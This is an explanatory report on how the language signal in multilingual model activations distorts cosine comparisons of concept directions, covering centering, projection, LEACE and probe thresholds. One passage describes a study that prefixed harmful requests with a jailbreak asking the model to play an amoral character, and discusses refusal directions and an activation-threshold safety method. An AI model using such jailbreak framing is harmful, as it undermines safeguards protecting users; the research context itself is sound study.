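# Removing language identity before comparing concept directions across languages

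## Concept directions and the language signal in activations

A multilingual language model handles many languages with one set of weights. As it processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which researchers study to learn how the model represents meaning. Much of this work treats a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. For example, text might become more positive along one direction and more formal along another. If the direction for positive sentiment is the same in English and Swahili, a tool built on plentiful English data has a good chance of working in a language with very little data. This is hard to check because the same numbers also encode which language the text is in, often strongly enough to distort the comparison.

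A researcher runs a few hundred positive and a few hundred negative English reviews through a model and derives a sentiment direction, then does the same with Swahili reviews. She computes the cosine similarity between the two directions, which can range from −1 to 1, and gets 0.4. This score alone doesn't show whether the model has one sentiment direction that is blurred by something about the two languages, or two unrelated ones in a model where any two directions would score 0.4.

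Published cosines can be much higher and no easier to interpret. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) derives sentiment directions from lists of positive and negative words in three small open models. It reports cosines between English and Javanese of 0.968 in Meta's Llama-3.2, 0.983 in Google's Gemma-3 and 0.912 in Alibaba's Qwen-3, and takes them as a sign of a "universal" sentiment axis. But when Llama-3.2 was steered along the English direction, only 4.7% of its continuations of Javanese prompts had the intended sentiment and were still in Javanese, compared with 66.4% for English. Part of that gap comes from the model's weak Javanese, since only about 30% of the steered texts stayed in the language. The word lists are also machine translations of one English list, which makes some agreement likely.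 It is hard to judge whether 0.968 is evidence of a shared axis without knowing the cosine between the directions for two unrelated concepts in the same model.

### What goes into the cosine

An activation, written h, is the vector of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer. It has 768 entries in the older models below and 3,072 in the Llama model above. To represent a whole word or sentence, researchers often average the activations of its tokens.

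A concept centroid is the average of the activations of many examples of one concept. A contrast direction is the mean activation over examples with the concept minus the mean over examples without it. The researcher's two sentiment directions are contrast directions. "Concept direction" is the broader term for any vector that someone takes to represent a concept, however they found it.

The cosine of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by their lengths:

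cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. The typical size of their cosine is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so for d = 2,560 it is around 0.02. A cosine of 0.4 would be very large compared with that.

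Activations crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, which raises the cosine similarity even between unrelated activations. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1, so the high similarity came entirely from the component they shared. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) measured anisotropy in multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model that covers 104 languages. Across 1,000 random pairs of token activations per language from the last layer, the average cosine was 0.24 in English and 0.27 in Swahili, whereas evenly spread activations would average roughly zero. These baselines apply to raw activations. A contrast direction is less affected because the subtraction removes whatever both groups share, though differences can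 also crowd into a few directions.

Each language has its own mean activation, and the language subspace is the space spanned by the differences between these means. For 88 languages, it has at most 87 dimensions, however many dimensions the model has.

### An additive model of an activation

The usual way to reason about all this is to write an activation as a sum of four parts. For concept c in language ℓ:

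h = m + μ_c + λ_ℓ + ε_{c,ℓ}

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) fits this equation to NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For *mizu*, the Japanese word for "water", the terms are as follows.

- m is the grand mean, the average activation over all concepts and all languages. It has nothing to do with water or with Japanese in particular. Every word gets it.
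- μ_water is the concept part: average "water", *Wasser*, *maji*, *mizu* and all the others, then subtract m.
- λ_Japanese is the language offset: average all the Japanese words on the list, whatever they mean, then subtract m. Anything that Japanese words have in common as Japanese words ends up here.
- ε is the interaction residual, which is whatever the other three leave over. Japanese has a separate word for hot water, *yu*, so *mizu* covers less than "water" does, and the model may place it a little off the multilingual average. Accidents of how the model splits the word into tokens land in ε too.

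The terms are unique once the concept parts are required to sum to zero over all concepts and the language offsets to sum to zero over all languages. Without these conditions, one could add any vector to every λ, subtract it from m, and leave every activation unchanged. If every concept appears once in every language, the plain averages above are also the least-squares estimates. Real collections of text are rarely this balanced. If the Swahili sample contains more complaints than the English one, for example, the estimate of λ_Swahili will include some negative sentiment.

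This equation always holds because ε absorbs any misfit. It is informative only if ε is small, or at least has no structure that matters. In NLLB-200, ε is slightly larger than the language part when the input is a single word.

Mathewson's own example shows why the split is useful. He put the word for water in 29 languages into the English frame "I drink …" and compared the resulting activations. The cosines were above 0.93 even between unrelated language families. Some of that similarity would appear for any drinkable noun, because every activation contains m and every word sat in the same English sentence. The high cosines alone therefore don't establish a universal concept of water.

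The model also has a consequence for contrast directions. Subtract one activation from another in the same language and, Mathewson notes, the offset drops out:

h_{a,ℓ} − h_{b,ℓ} = (μ_a − μ_b) + (ε_{a,ℓ} − ε_{b,ℓ})

A Swahili sentiment direction made only from Swahili text therefore has no λ_Swahili in it, as long as the additive model holds.

### Subtracting the language mean

The idea that language shifts activations by a roughly constant vector goes back to work on multilingual BERT. Google trained that model on Wikipedia text without marking the language or explicitly encouraging similar representations for translations. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took 5,000 sentence pairs, computed the average vector from an English sentence to its German translation, and added it to each English sentence's vector. The nearest German sentence was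 the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. Accuracy varied across layers in a similar way for English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu.

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, turned this into a general procedure, per-language centering, that needs no translated pairs. They averaged the activations of many sentences in a language to get its centroid, then subtracted the centroid from every activation in that language. In the notation above, this removes m + λ_ℓ and leaves μ_c + ε. In their 2020 paper, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, they gave the intuition that function words and other constant features of a language dominate its mean, while the things that vary from sentence to sentence, presumably most of the meaning, average out.

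Their main test was to find a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates by cosine similarity alone, across six languages. Centering raised accuracy from 77.6% to 83.8% in multilingual BERT, and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R, a later model from Facebook with more training data. The shift therefore interferes with matching, but it is not the whole difference between languages, because a linear map fitted on a few thousand translated sentences reached 98.3% and 99.6% respectively.

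Libovický and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify the language of a sentence, before and after centering, but the results are harder to interpret. In the 2019 paper, its accuracy on averaged multilingual BERT activations fell from 91.9% to 28.5%. In the 2020 paper, it fell only from 96.0% to 85.3%. In theory, a linear classifier trained in the usual way should drop to about chance once all the language means coincide, as it did with older, context-free word vectors for 44 languages (from 99.5% to 2.3%). The 85.3% is therefore odd, and the retrieval scores for multilingual BERT, which are the same in both papers, are more reliable evidence. Libovický and colleagues also point out that centering a text requires already knowing its language, which limits the method in practice.

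### Whether languages fill the same space

If languages differed only by a constant shift, their activations would look alike once their means were aligned. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) tested this on XLM-R in 88 languages.

For each language they collected up to 262,000 token activations and found the directions in which these vary most, keeping enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance. The median was 335 directions out of 768. Together with the language's mean, these directions define what they call the language's affine subspace, roughly the region that its activations fill. (It is a different thing from the language subspace defined earlier, which concerns only how the means differ.) Write V_A for the matrix whose columns are language A's directions and h̄_A for its mean, which is m + λ_A in the additive model.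 Projecting an activation onto A's affine subspace is then

Proj_A(h) = V_A V_Aᵀ (h − h̄_A) + h̄_A

The projection subtracts the mean from the activation, keeps only the part that lies along A's directions, and adds the mean back. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activation. If the projection removed information the model uses to predict missing words, those predictions get worse and perplexity rises. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the right word, so lower is better.

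Chang and colleagues ran text in language A through three versions of the projection. With A's own directions and A's own mean, perplexity rose only slightly, even though more than half the dimensions were gone. With the directions and mean of another language B, it rose substantially. Taken alone, that result would suggest that each language has its own private region. But this version moves the activation to a different place as well as flattening it, so either change could do the damage. The third version separates the two by keeping B's directions and using A's mean:

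Proj_{B,A}(h) = V_B V_Bᵀ (h − h̄_A) + h̄_A

Now perplexity was only moderately higher than with A's own directions, particularly in the middle layers. At least in the deeper layers, most of the harm in the second version came from using the wrong mean.

They also compared the shapes of the regions with a distance measure that ignores means. In layers six to eleven, the average distance between two languages equalled the distance between a language and a copy of itself either rotated by less than five degrees or stretched or shrunk by a factor of just under 1.6 along every axis. The scaling suggests a larger difference than the rotation does, since a factor of 1.6 in length is about 2.5 in variance. The shapes can fairly be called similar, but not identical.

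XLM-R also uses the difference between two languages' means to determine which language's words it predicts. Adding h̄_B − h̄_A to the activations of text in language A made the model predict many more words of language B. Combined with the projection onto B, this shift raised the share of predicted tokens from B's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the share from A's vocabulary from 75% to 21%.

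These results come from one model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European. Chang and colleagues also warn that the differences between means probably reflect topic as well as language, because people write about different things on the Swahili web and the English web.

A model can represent two languages in the same few hundred dimensions but still encode sentiment along different axes in each. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that activations from two languages may be distributed identically along an axis that encodes a different feature in each. They checked this for part of speech and found that a single set of axes separated nouns, verbs and adjectives regardless of language. A researcher comparing sentiment directions in two languages would need to check sentiment separately.

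### Two opposite errors

Her design is fairly safe because she subtracts Swahili activations from Swahili activations and English from English, so the language offsets cancel. Many comparisons are done less carefully, and the language signal can then bias the results in either direction.

The language signal can hide a shared direction. Suppose a researcher has no negative Swahili reviews and uses negative English ones instead. Her Swahili direction now contains the language difference λ_Swahili − λ_English as well as the sentiment part. Her English direction doesn't contain this difference, so the cosine between the two directions can fall close to zero even if the model represents sentiment identically in both languages.

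The language signal can also make unrelated concepts look similar. Suppose a researcher builds one direction for sentiment and another for cooking, and in both cases the examples with the concept are in Swahili and those without it are in English. Both directions then contain the same offset between English and Swahili. If that offset is large enough, the two directions will be nearly parallel.

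## How the language signal hides or imitates a shared direction

The way a researcher builds two vectors determines whether the language signal raises, lowers or doesn't change their cosine. With the additive model, she can work out this effect for each method in advance. The examples labelled "constructed" use invented lengths to keep the arithmetic simple, and their parts are at right angles to one another.

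### Raw centroids

The simplest method is to average the activations for each concept in each language and compare the averages. Suppose the grand mean has length G, every language offset has length L, every concept part has length C, and there is no residual. The centroids of one concept in two languages have the grand mean and the concept part in common, so their cosine is

(G² + C²) / (G² + L² + C²)

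For unrelated concepts in different languages, the C² in the numerator disappears. The table gives the results for G = 10, L = 3 and C = 1, with many languages and many concepts.

| Pair of centroids (constructed) | Raw | Global centering | Per-language centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different languages | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Unrelated concepts, different languages | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated concepts, same language | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |

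A raw score of 0.92 for the same concept is weak evidence of sharing, because unrelated concepts score 0.91. Of the 110 units of squared length in each centroid, 100 come from the grand mean, nine from the language and one from the concept. Global centering removes only the grand mean, so language makes up nine of the remaining ten units. A concept that the model represents identically in every language then scores 0.10, which hides the sharing. Per-language centering gives the right answer in every row.

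*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the raw cosine between random pairs of sentences in XLM-R averaged 0.92 in layer eight and 0.99 in the last layer. One of the 768 dimensions contributed 0.77 of the 0.92. A sentence model derived from XLM-R and trained on translated text averaged only 0.35 in layer eight, so a cosine that would be unremarkable in one model can be high in another.

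The constructed example leaves out the residual, which is large in real models. If its length is E, the cosine for the same concept becomes C²/(C² + L² + E²) after global centering and C²/(C² + E²) after per-language centering. Mathewson reports that for single words in NLLB-200, concepts account for 44.7% of the variance around the grand mean, languages for 25.7% and the residual for 29.6%. The formulas therefore predict cosines of about 0.45 and 0.60, and the average distances he measured correspond to 0.43 and 0.59. The additive model fits these measurements closely, and its residual term explains why real cosines stay well below 1 even after per-language centering.

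The bottom row of the table shows that two unrelated concepts in one language can look more alike than a concept and its own translation. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) tested real text embeddings and found that the average cosine distance from a sentence to its translation was 85.6% of the distance to a sentence in the same language with different content. In the additive model, the distance to the translation comes from L² and E², and the distance to the unrelated sentence comes from C² and E². The language offset L would then be at most about 93% as long as C, the part that carries the meaning. This is well below the constructed ratio of three to one, but still large enough to make raw cosines a poor guide to shared meaning.

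The effect of global centering also depends on the number of languages. The language offsets must sum to zero, so with only two languages they point in exactly opposite directions. With the same constructed lengths, the cosine is then −0.80 for the same concept and −0.90 for unrelated ones. Someone who compares only English and Swahili and subtracts their joint mean could conclude that the model represents every concept in opposite directions in the two languages.

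When researchers average over the tokens of a text, its length can also raise the cosine. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's activation as a shared vector plus random scatter. Averaging n tokens keeps the shared vector intact and divides the squared length of the scatter by n. If ρ is the squared length of the scatter divided by that of the shared vector, two unrelated texts of n₁ and n₂ tokens have an expected cosine of roughly

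1 / √((1 + ρ/n₁)(1 + ρ/n₂))

In a test on random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, without any language model, the cosine followed the formula. With the test's settings, ρ is about 41, so the cosine is about 0.02 between two single vectors and about 0.71 between two averages of 100 vectors each. For English sentences and their translations in the language model Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two texts' lengths explained 23% of the variance in cosine for French and 33% for German.

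Real tokens in a sentence depend on one another, so averaging them should cancel less of the scatter than the formula assumes. Results for multilingual BERT are loosely consistent with this. Hämmerl and colleagues found sentence-level averages of 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili, well above the token-level averages of 0.24 and 0.27 that Rajaee and Pilehvar found, although the two teams used different versions of the model.

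In Mitra and Kumar's formula, texts with fewer tokens have lower cosines, so it doesn't support their suggestion that English looks like a hub for other languages because tokenizers split English text into few tokens. The formula does predict inflated similarity between languages whose text takes many tokens, and they cite evidence that some languages need 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens as English for the same sentence. Subtracting the shared vector removes this inflation.

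### Contrast directions within one language

The researcher's own directions avoid all of this, because the grand mean and the language offset cancel in them. The cancellation doesn't even require the additive model. If she subtracts any fixed vector v from every Swahili activation, the contrast stays the same:

(h̄₊ − v) − (h̄₋ − v) = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the mean activations of her positive and negative Swahili reviews. Therefore, neither per-language nor global centering can change the cosine between her two directions. If someone reports that centering raised the agreement between such directions, some other step must also have changed. Projecting out a language subspace, however, can change the contrast because it deletes dimensions.

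Her cosine of 0.4 still needs an explanation. Write D for the length of the shared difference μ₊ − μ₋, and σ for the typical length of the part that is specific to each language, ε₊ − ε₋. If those language-specific parts are unrelated, the cosine between two languages' directions is about

D² / (D² + σ²)

(The formula in Mathewson for the cosine between one language's direction and the average over all languages is the square root of this.) A cosine of 0.4 would mean that σ² is 1.5 times D².

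Ranking concepts by how universal they look is also risky, because the formula gives higher scores to concepts whose classes are further apart. In a constructed case with σ = 1, a concept whose classes are 2 apart scores 0.8 and one whose classes are 1 apart scores 0.5, even though both vary by the same amount across languages. Mathewson found this pattern in NLLB-200, where the further apart two concepts were, the more consistent their difference was across languages (correlation 0.84). σ can also be small even when each residual is large. If Swahili displaces positive and negative reviews in the same way, most of the displacement cancels along with the offset.

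Some of σ may be sampling noise. Suppose, in another constructed case, that individual reviews lie about 10 units from their class mean and the class means are 1 unit apart. With 200 reviews per class, the error in the estimated difference has a squared length of 100/200 + 100/200 = 1. Directions computed from two independent sets of English reviews would then have a cosine of 0.5. With 2,000 reviews per class, the cosine would be 0.91.

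To estimate the effect of noise, the researcher should extract each direction twice from separate samples. If the two English directions have cosine r₁ with each other and the two Swahili directions have cosine r₂, noise lowers the cosine between the English and Swahili directions to about √(r₁r₂) times its noise-free value.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated their extractions in this way. Their direction is the mean activation when Qwen3-32B answers as its usual assistant persona minus the mean when it plays a role, such as a hacker or a shaman. The cosine between the English and Swahili directions was 0.378, compared with 0.969 between two English runs and 0.886 between two Swahili runs. Correcting for noise raises 0.378 only to about 0.41, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. But repeated runs don't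 reveal a fault they share, and an unchecked machine translation could introduce one.

Even a good translation changes more than the language. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares translated versions of the same mathematical problems, notes that translation also alters tokenization and wording, and possibly how the model represents the mathematics. It therefore calls what it measures "language-associated variation". Similarly, it is hard to tell how much of the residual in a contrast direction comes from how the model represents sentiment in Swahili and how much comes from the translator's choice of words.

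### Language leak

The offset cancels only if both classes contain the same mix of languages. A researcher can break this condition without noticing, even when every prompt is in Swahili, if she takes activations from the model's answers and one class of prompts makes it answer in English more often. The resulting language leak adds a term to her direction:

(p − q)(λ_English − λ_Swahili)

where p is the share of English answers in the class with the concept and q is the share in the class without it.

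Yoo and colleagues observed the behaviour that causes this in an experiment with harmful requests in nine languages. Before each request they placed a jailbreak text, which asks the model to play an amoral character. When this text was in English, the model often answered in English whatever the language of the request, so they translated the text as well as the requests.

Even a modest leak of language identity can distort a concept direction. Suppose the concept difference has length 1 and the language difference has length 3. If 20% of the answers in one class are in English and none in the other are, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.86 with the true concept direction. At 50%, the cosine falls to 0.55. An English direction for the same concept has no such leak, so comparing the two makes the concept look less shared than it is.

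Leaks can instead make directions from two non-English languages look more alike than they are. If the model answers some Swahili and Yoruba prompts in English, both directions can contain λ_English. With 50% leaks and offsets of equal length, directions for two unrelated concepts, one from Swahili and one from Yoruba, would have a cosine of about 0.35. Centering by the language of the prompt doesn't remove this similarity, because it subtracts the same Swahili mean from both classes. The researcher has to identify the language of each answer and either discard the English ones or balance them across the classes.

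Language identity may leak into refusal directions, which separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the tokens that typically open a refusal in each language. For Yoruba prompts to Llama-3.1-8B the token is "I", which suggests that the model refuses in English. The evidence is weak because the same token could begin a Yoruba word. They also took activations at the end of the prompt, before any answer exists, so a leak would require those activations to reflect the language of the coming answer.

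Steering with the direction would also expose a leaked language part. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) added vectors for a chosen language to the activations of several models without naming that language in the prompt. In Llama and Gemma, this set the output language more effectively than a written instruction did. A sentiment direction with a large leak could therefore change the output language along with the sentiment, and the share of steered texts that switch language is easy to measure.

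### Pooled data with unequal class shares

A researcher with little data may pool all her languages and compute one contrast over the lot. This works if positive and negative examples are divided among the languages in the same proportions. Otherwise, for two languages A and B, the pooled contrast is

(μ₊ − μ₋) + (a₊ − a₋)(λ_A − λ_B)

where a₊ is language A's share of the positive examples and a₋ is its share of the negative ones. Residuals aside, this is the same arithmetic as a leak, except that the imbalance comes from the dataset.

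The table shows constructed cases with equal amounts of data in two languages, a concept difference of length 1 and a language difference of length 3. The last column gives the cosine between pooled directions for two unrelated concepts whose data have the same imbalance.

| Positive examples in A / in B (constructed) | Length of language part | Cosine with the true concept | Cosine between unrelated concepts |
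|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 75% / 25% | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 90% / 10% | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

When 90% of the examples in one language are positive and only 10% in the other, the pooled "sentiment" direction mostly distinguishes the two languages. If the data for the second concept had the opposite imbalance, the cosine between the two concept directions would be −0.85. A smaller imbalance, such as 55% and 45%, has little effect, though a language difference of length 10 would lower the pooled direction's cosine with the true concept to 0.71.

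When labels are unevenly distributed across languages, a linear classifier trained on the pooled examples tends to learn language along with the concept, because a text's language helps predict its label. The safest remedy is to compute the contrast within each language and average the results, which requires examples of both classes in every language. Subtracting each language's mean first removes the offset between languages, but if one language's examples are mostly positive reviews, it also removes some of the sentiment.

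### Agreement from shared text

Directions from two languages can also agree because the texts have something in common, even when each direction comes from one language alone. For example, many place names look the same in English, German and Spanish, and their spelling can help predict where a place is. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined published work that predicted the coordinates of places from Llama-2 activations. Counts of short letter sequences in the names, without a language model, explained 61% of the variance in the coordinates of places worldwide.

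Garg's analysis is not multilingual, but it bears fairly directly on comparisons between languages. A "geography direction" from German text and one from Spanish text could agree because both pick up the letters of the same names. In Garg's analysis, the activations predicted coordinates much better than the letters alone did, so spelling explained only part of the result. His remedy, reporting how well the input text alone predicts the label, would also apply to multilingual studies. If a text-only classifier trained on German names also works on Spanish ones, some agreement between the directions is to be expected.

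Loanwords cause a similar problem. In Mathewson's data, international words such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" had an average raw similarity of 0.89 across languages, and their spellings overlapped about twice as much as those of core vocabulary. But among the core words in 92 Latin-script languages, spelling accounted for only about 1% of the differences in how closely concepts matched.

The sentence around a word matters more. Mathewson's English sentence frame raised the average similarity of a concept across languages from 0.45 to 0.58, because the model mixes information from neighbouring tokens into each word's representation. The ranking of concepts barely changed, so the frame is mainly a problem when reporting absolute scores.

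A template cancels in a contrast direction if both classes share it, but not if it appears in only one. In the study by Yoo and colleagues, the role-playing answers followed a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, while the ordinary answers had none. Each of their directions may therefore include the effect of having any system prompt, which could be similar in every language and would raise the cosines between them. If so, the low English–Swahili cosine is harder to dismiss, but some of the agreement among other languages may have little to do with the assistant persona.

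### Measures that ignore the offset

Euclidean distances within a language don't depend on the offset. The distance between "water" and "fire" in Swahili is ‖h_water − h_fire‖, and λ_Swahili cancels in the subtraction. A researcher can therefore tabulate the distances between all pairs of concepts in each language and correlate the tables across languages without centering first.

Cosines within a language, however, depend on the length of its offset. After global centering, two unrelated concepts in the first constructed example have a cosine of 0.90 when the offset is 3 units long and 0.97 when it is 6. The longer offset makes the concepts look less distinct in that language.

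Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) also ignores offsets. It compares two tables of activations, X and Y, whose rows correspond to the same items, such as 500 English sentences and their Swahili translations. The first step is to subtract the mean of each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The column means of the Swahili table are simply the Swahili mean activation for those sentences, so the first step is per-language centering under another name. Mitra and Kumar, who recommend CKA as a replacement for the cosine, give the formula without this step. Omitting it would be serious: if both tables have large means, the uncentered score approaches 1 whatever the sentences are about.

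Neither measure can establish that two languages share a direction. Applying the same rotation to every Swahili activation preserves all the distances within Swahili and leaves the CKA with English unchanged. The English and Swahili sentiment directions could therefore be at right angles even when CKA equals 1. A high score means that the two languages arrange their concepts in a similar pattern, but CKA was not designed to test whether the English direction works on Swahili text.

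### Shared thresholds

The offset matters again when a linear probe applies one threshold to several languages. The probe gives each text a score, w·h, and labels it positive if the score exceeds the threshold. The offset adds w·λ to every score in a language, which shifts the scores relative to the threshold but preserves their order within that language.

Suppose English positives score 0.5 on average and negatives −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the threshold is 0. The probe correctly classifies 95% of the positives. If the Swahili offset lowers every score by 0.6, the probe correctly classifies only 37% of the Swahili positives. Yet in both languages, a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one 99% of the time.

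That last figure is the AUROC, a common summary of how well a probe works. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still be consistently overconfident or underconfident. A study that reports only AUROC within each language could miss a large offset.

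Thresholds often fail in practice. Yoo and colleagues examined a safety method that sets a minimum for the activation's position along the English assistant direction and raises anything below it. On average, the model's ordinary state was above the minimum in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the assistant in low-resource languages is already closer to role-playing. An offset that lowered all of a language's activations along the English direction would give the same result without bringing the assistant closer to role-playing in that language. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the ordinary state with role-playing in the same language.

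*Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure in speech models. Thresholds chosen to detect a given share of patients in the training languages consistently detected a smaller share in a new language. An offset alone should tend to raise that share in some languages and lower it in others, so the consistent shortfall suggests the disease signal was also weaker in the new language.

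Differences other than language can also cause a shift like this. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a cutoff tuned on one style of medical writing failed on another, even where AUROC held up.

*Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a probe on French to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then applied it to other languages. In languages more distant from French, the ordering of the scores worsened more clearly than their calibration (the match between predicted and actual success rates). A constant offset can't explain this, because it doesn't change the order of scores within a language. The probe must have relied partly on features that French doesn't fully share with those languages.

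## Three ways to remove the language signal

Per-language centering subtracts each language's offset, such as one that pushes every Swahili score below a probe's threshold. Projection deletes the directions in which languages differ. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) deletes as many dimensions as projection but changes the activations less. All three can make the language means equal, but they affect concept directions differently.

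The table shows the three methods applied to four activations, each with two coordinates. The numbers come from *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), and the sentiment and language labels were added for this report. The first coordinate is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative reviews. The second equals the first plus a language part, which is 1 for Swahili and −1 for English.

| Review | Original | Centering | Projection | LEACE |
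|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, Swahili | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Negative, Swahili | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Positive, English | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Negative, English | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The Swahili mean is (0, 1) and the English mean is (0, −1), so the languages differ only along the second axis. Sentiment also varies partly along that axis.

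### Per-language centering

Centering subtracts the mean activation of the text's language, h̄_ℓ, from each activation h, giving h' = h − h̄_ℓ. Because the mean depends on the language, every new text needs a language label too. To keep the grand mean, the researcher can subtract only the language's offset from it, λ_ℓ, giving h' = h − λ_ℓ. The two versions give the same result in the example because the grand mean is zero. Swahili points move down by 1 and English points move up by 1, so each review has the same position as its translation.

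Centering removes no dimensions, because the activations within a language still vary in all the same directions as before. It guarantees that the language means are equal on the texts used to compute them.

### Why equal means defeat linear classifiers

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

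Equal means are enough because the usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·h + b for each language. By convexity, its average loss over a language's texts is at least as large as the loss at their average scores. If all languages have the same mean activation, they also have the same average scores, whatever w is. The classifier therefore can't have a lower average loss than a constant guess that gives every text those average scores.

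Equal means are also necessary. If the Swahili mean differs from the mean of the other texts, tilting the best constant guess's Swahili score slightly in the direction of the difference gives Swahili texts a higher Swahili score on average than the other texts. A small enough tilt lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant guess was not the best.

"Better" here refers to the loss, and accuracy can still be above chance. In a made-up example, three English texts have scores of −1, −1 and 2, and three Swahili texts have scores of 1, 1 and −2. Both languages have a mean score of zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six texts correctly. Ordinary training with a convex loss wouldn't produce that threshold, because it would converge to the constant guess.

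The guarantee also depends on which texts the researcher averaged. Means rarely match exactly across corpora, and even a small mismatch can be enough to tell languages apart. If activations typically vary by 0.02 along a direction, a difference of 0.1 between two languages separates them almost perfectly. This could account for some of the 85.3% accuracy that Libovický and colleagues found after centering.

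Representations of translations can be very similar and still differ by language. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between translations in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model. A linear probe on that layer still identified a sentence's language with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.8 out of 100 on a dataset of about 200 languages.

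### Projecting out a language subspace

Projection requires language labels or translations only while the researcher is working out the subspace. Afterwards she can apply it to text in an unknown language. She puts r perpendicular directions of length 1 into the columns of a matrix U and computes

h' = h − UUᵀh

Uᵀh measures how far the activation extends along each direction, and multiplying by U turns those r numbers back into a vector to subtract. The result lies in a subspace with r fewer dimensions. If the altered activation has to go back into the model, h − UUᵀ(h − m) is safer because it leaves the overall average, m, unchanged.

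The language means become equal only if the columns of U span every difference between them. For k languages this takes at most k − 1 dimensions, because every difference is a combination of the k − 1 differences between the first language's mean and each of the others.

In the example, U is the second axis, so all four points end up on the first axis. Each review again coincides with its translation, but the sentiment contrast within each language shrinks from (2, 2) to (2, 0).

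### Finding the subspace

The simplest way to get U is from the language means. In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put the means of L languages side by side as the columns of a matrix and subtract the average column from each. They then apply singular value decomposition, which returns perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation between the means each accounts for. They use the first r directions as U, and by default keep all L − 1. (Their printed pseudocode divides the sum of the columns by the number of dimensions, but their proof requires dividing by the number of languages.) Finally, they make the vector that all languages share perpendicular to the subspace, which doesn't change the subspace.

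Means were computed from 10,000 web sentences per language, and cosine similarity was then used to search for translations in Tatoeba, a collection of up to 1,000 sentences per language with English translations. Multilingual BERT's accuracy, averaged over 36 languages, was 37.5% without correction, 39.6% with centering and 44.6% with projection. The corresponding figures for XLM-R were 57.7%, 61.1% and 65.1%.

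Both corrections equalise the means of the web sentences, so that can't be why projection did better. Projection may have done better because the language offsets in Tatoeba's sentences differ in length from those in web text. Centering always subtracts the web offset, whereas projection removes everything along the language directions. This includes variation between sentences of the same language, and removing it helps if it has little to do with meaning.

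Xie and colleagues offer some evidence that the variation is largely grammatical. They compared English with the other languages using only the removed part of multilingual BERT's activations. The resulting similarities had a correlation of 0.69 with published measures of syntactic similarity. The subspace could still contain some meaning.

Removing every available dimension didn't always give the best accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on English Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews in English, German, French and Japanese. In XLM-R, removing two dimensions raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.4%, but removing all three gave only 81.3%. Most of the drop came from French, where removing the third dimension lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 77.9%. When they computed the means from Wikipedia instead of web text, removing the third dimension raised French accuracy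 from 81.2% to 81.8%. It is therefore worth testing more than one source for the means.

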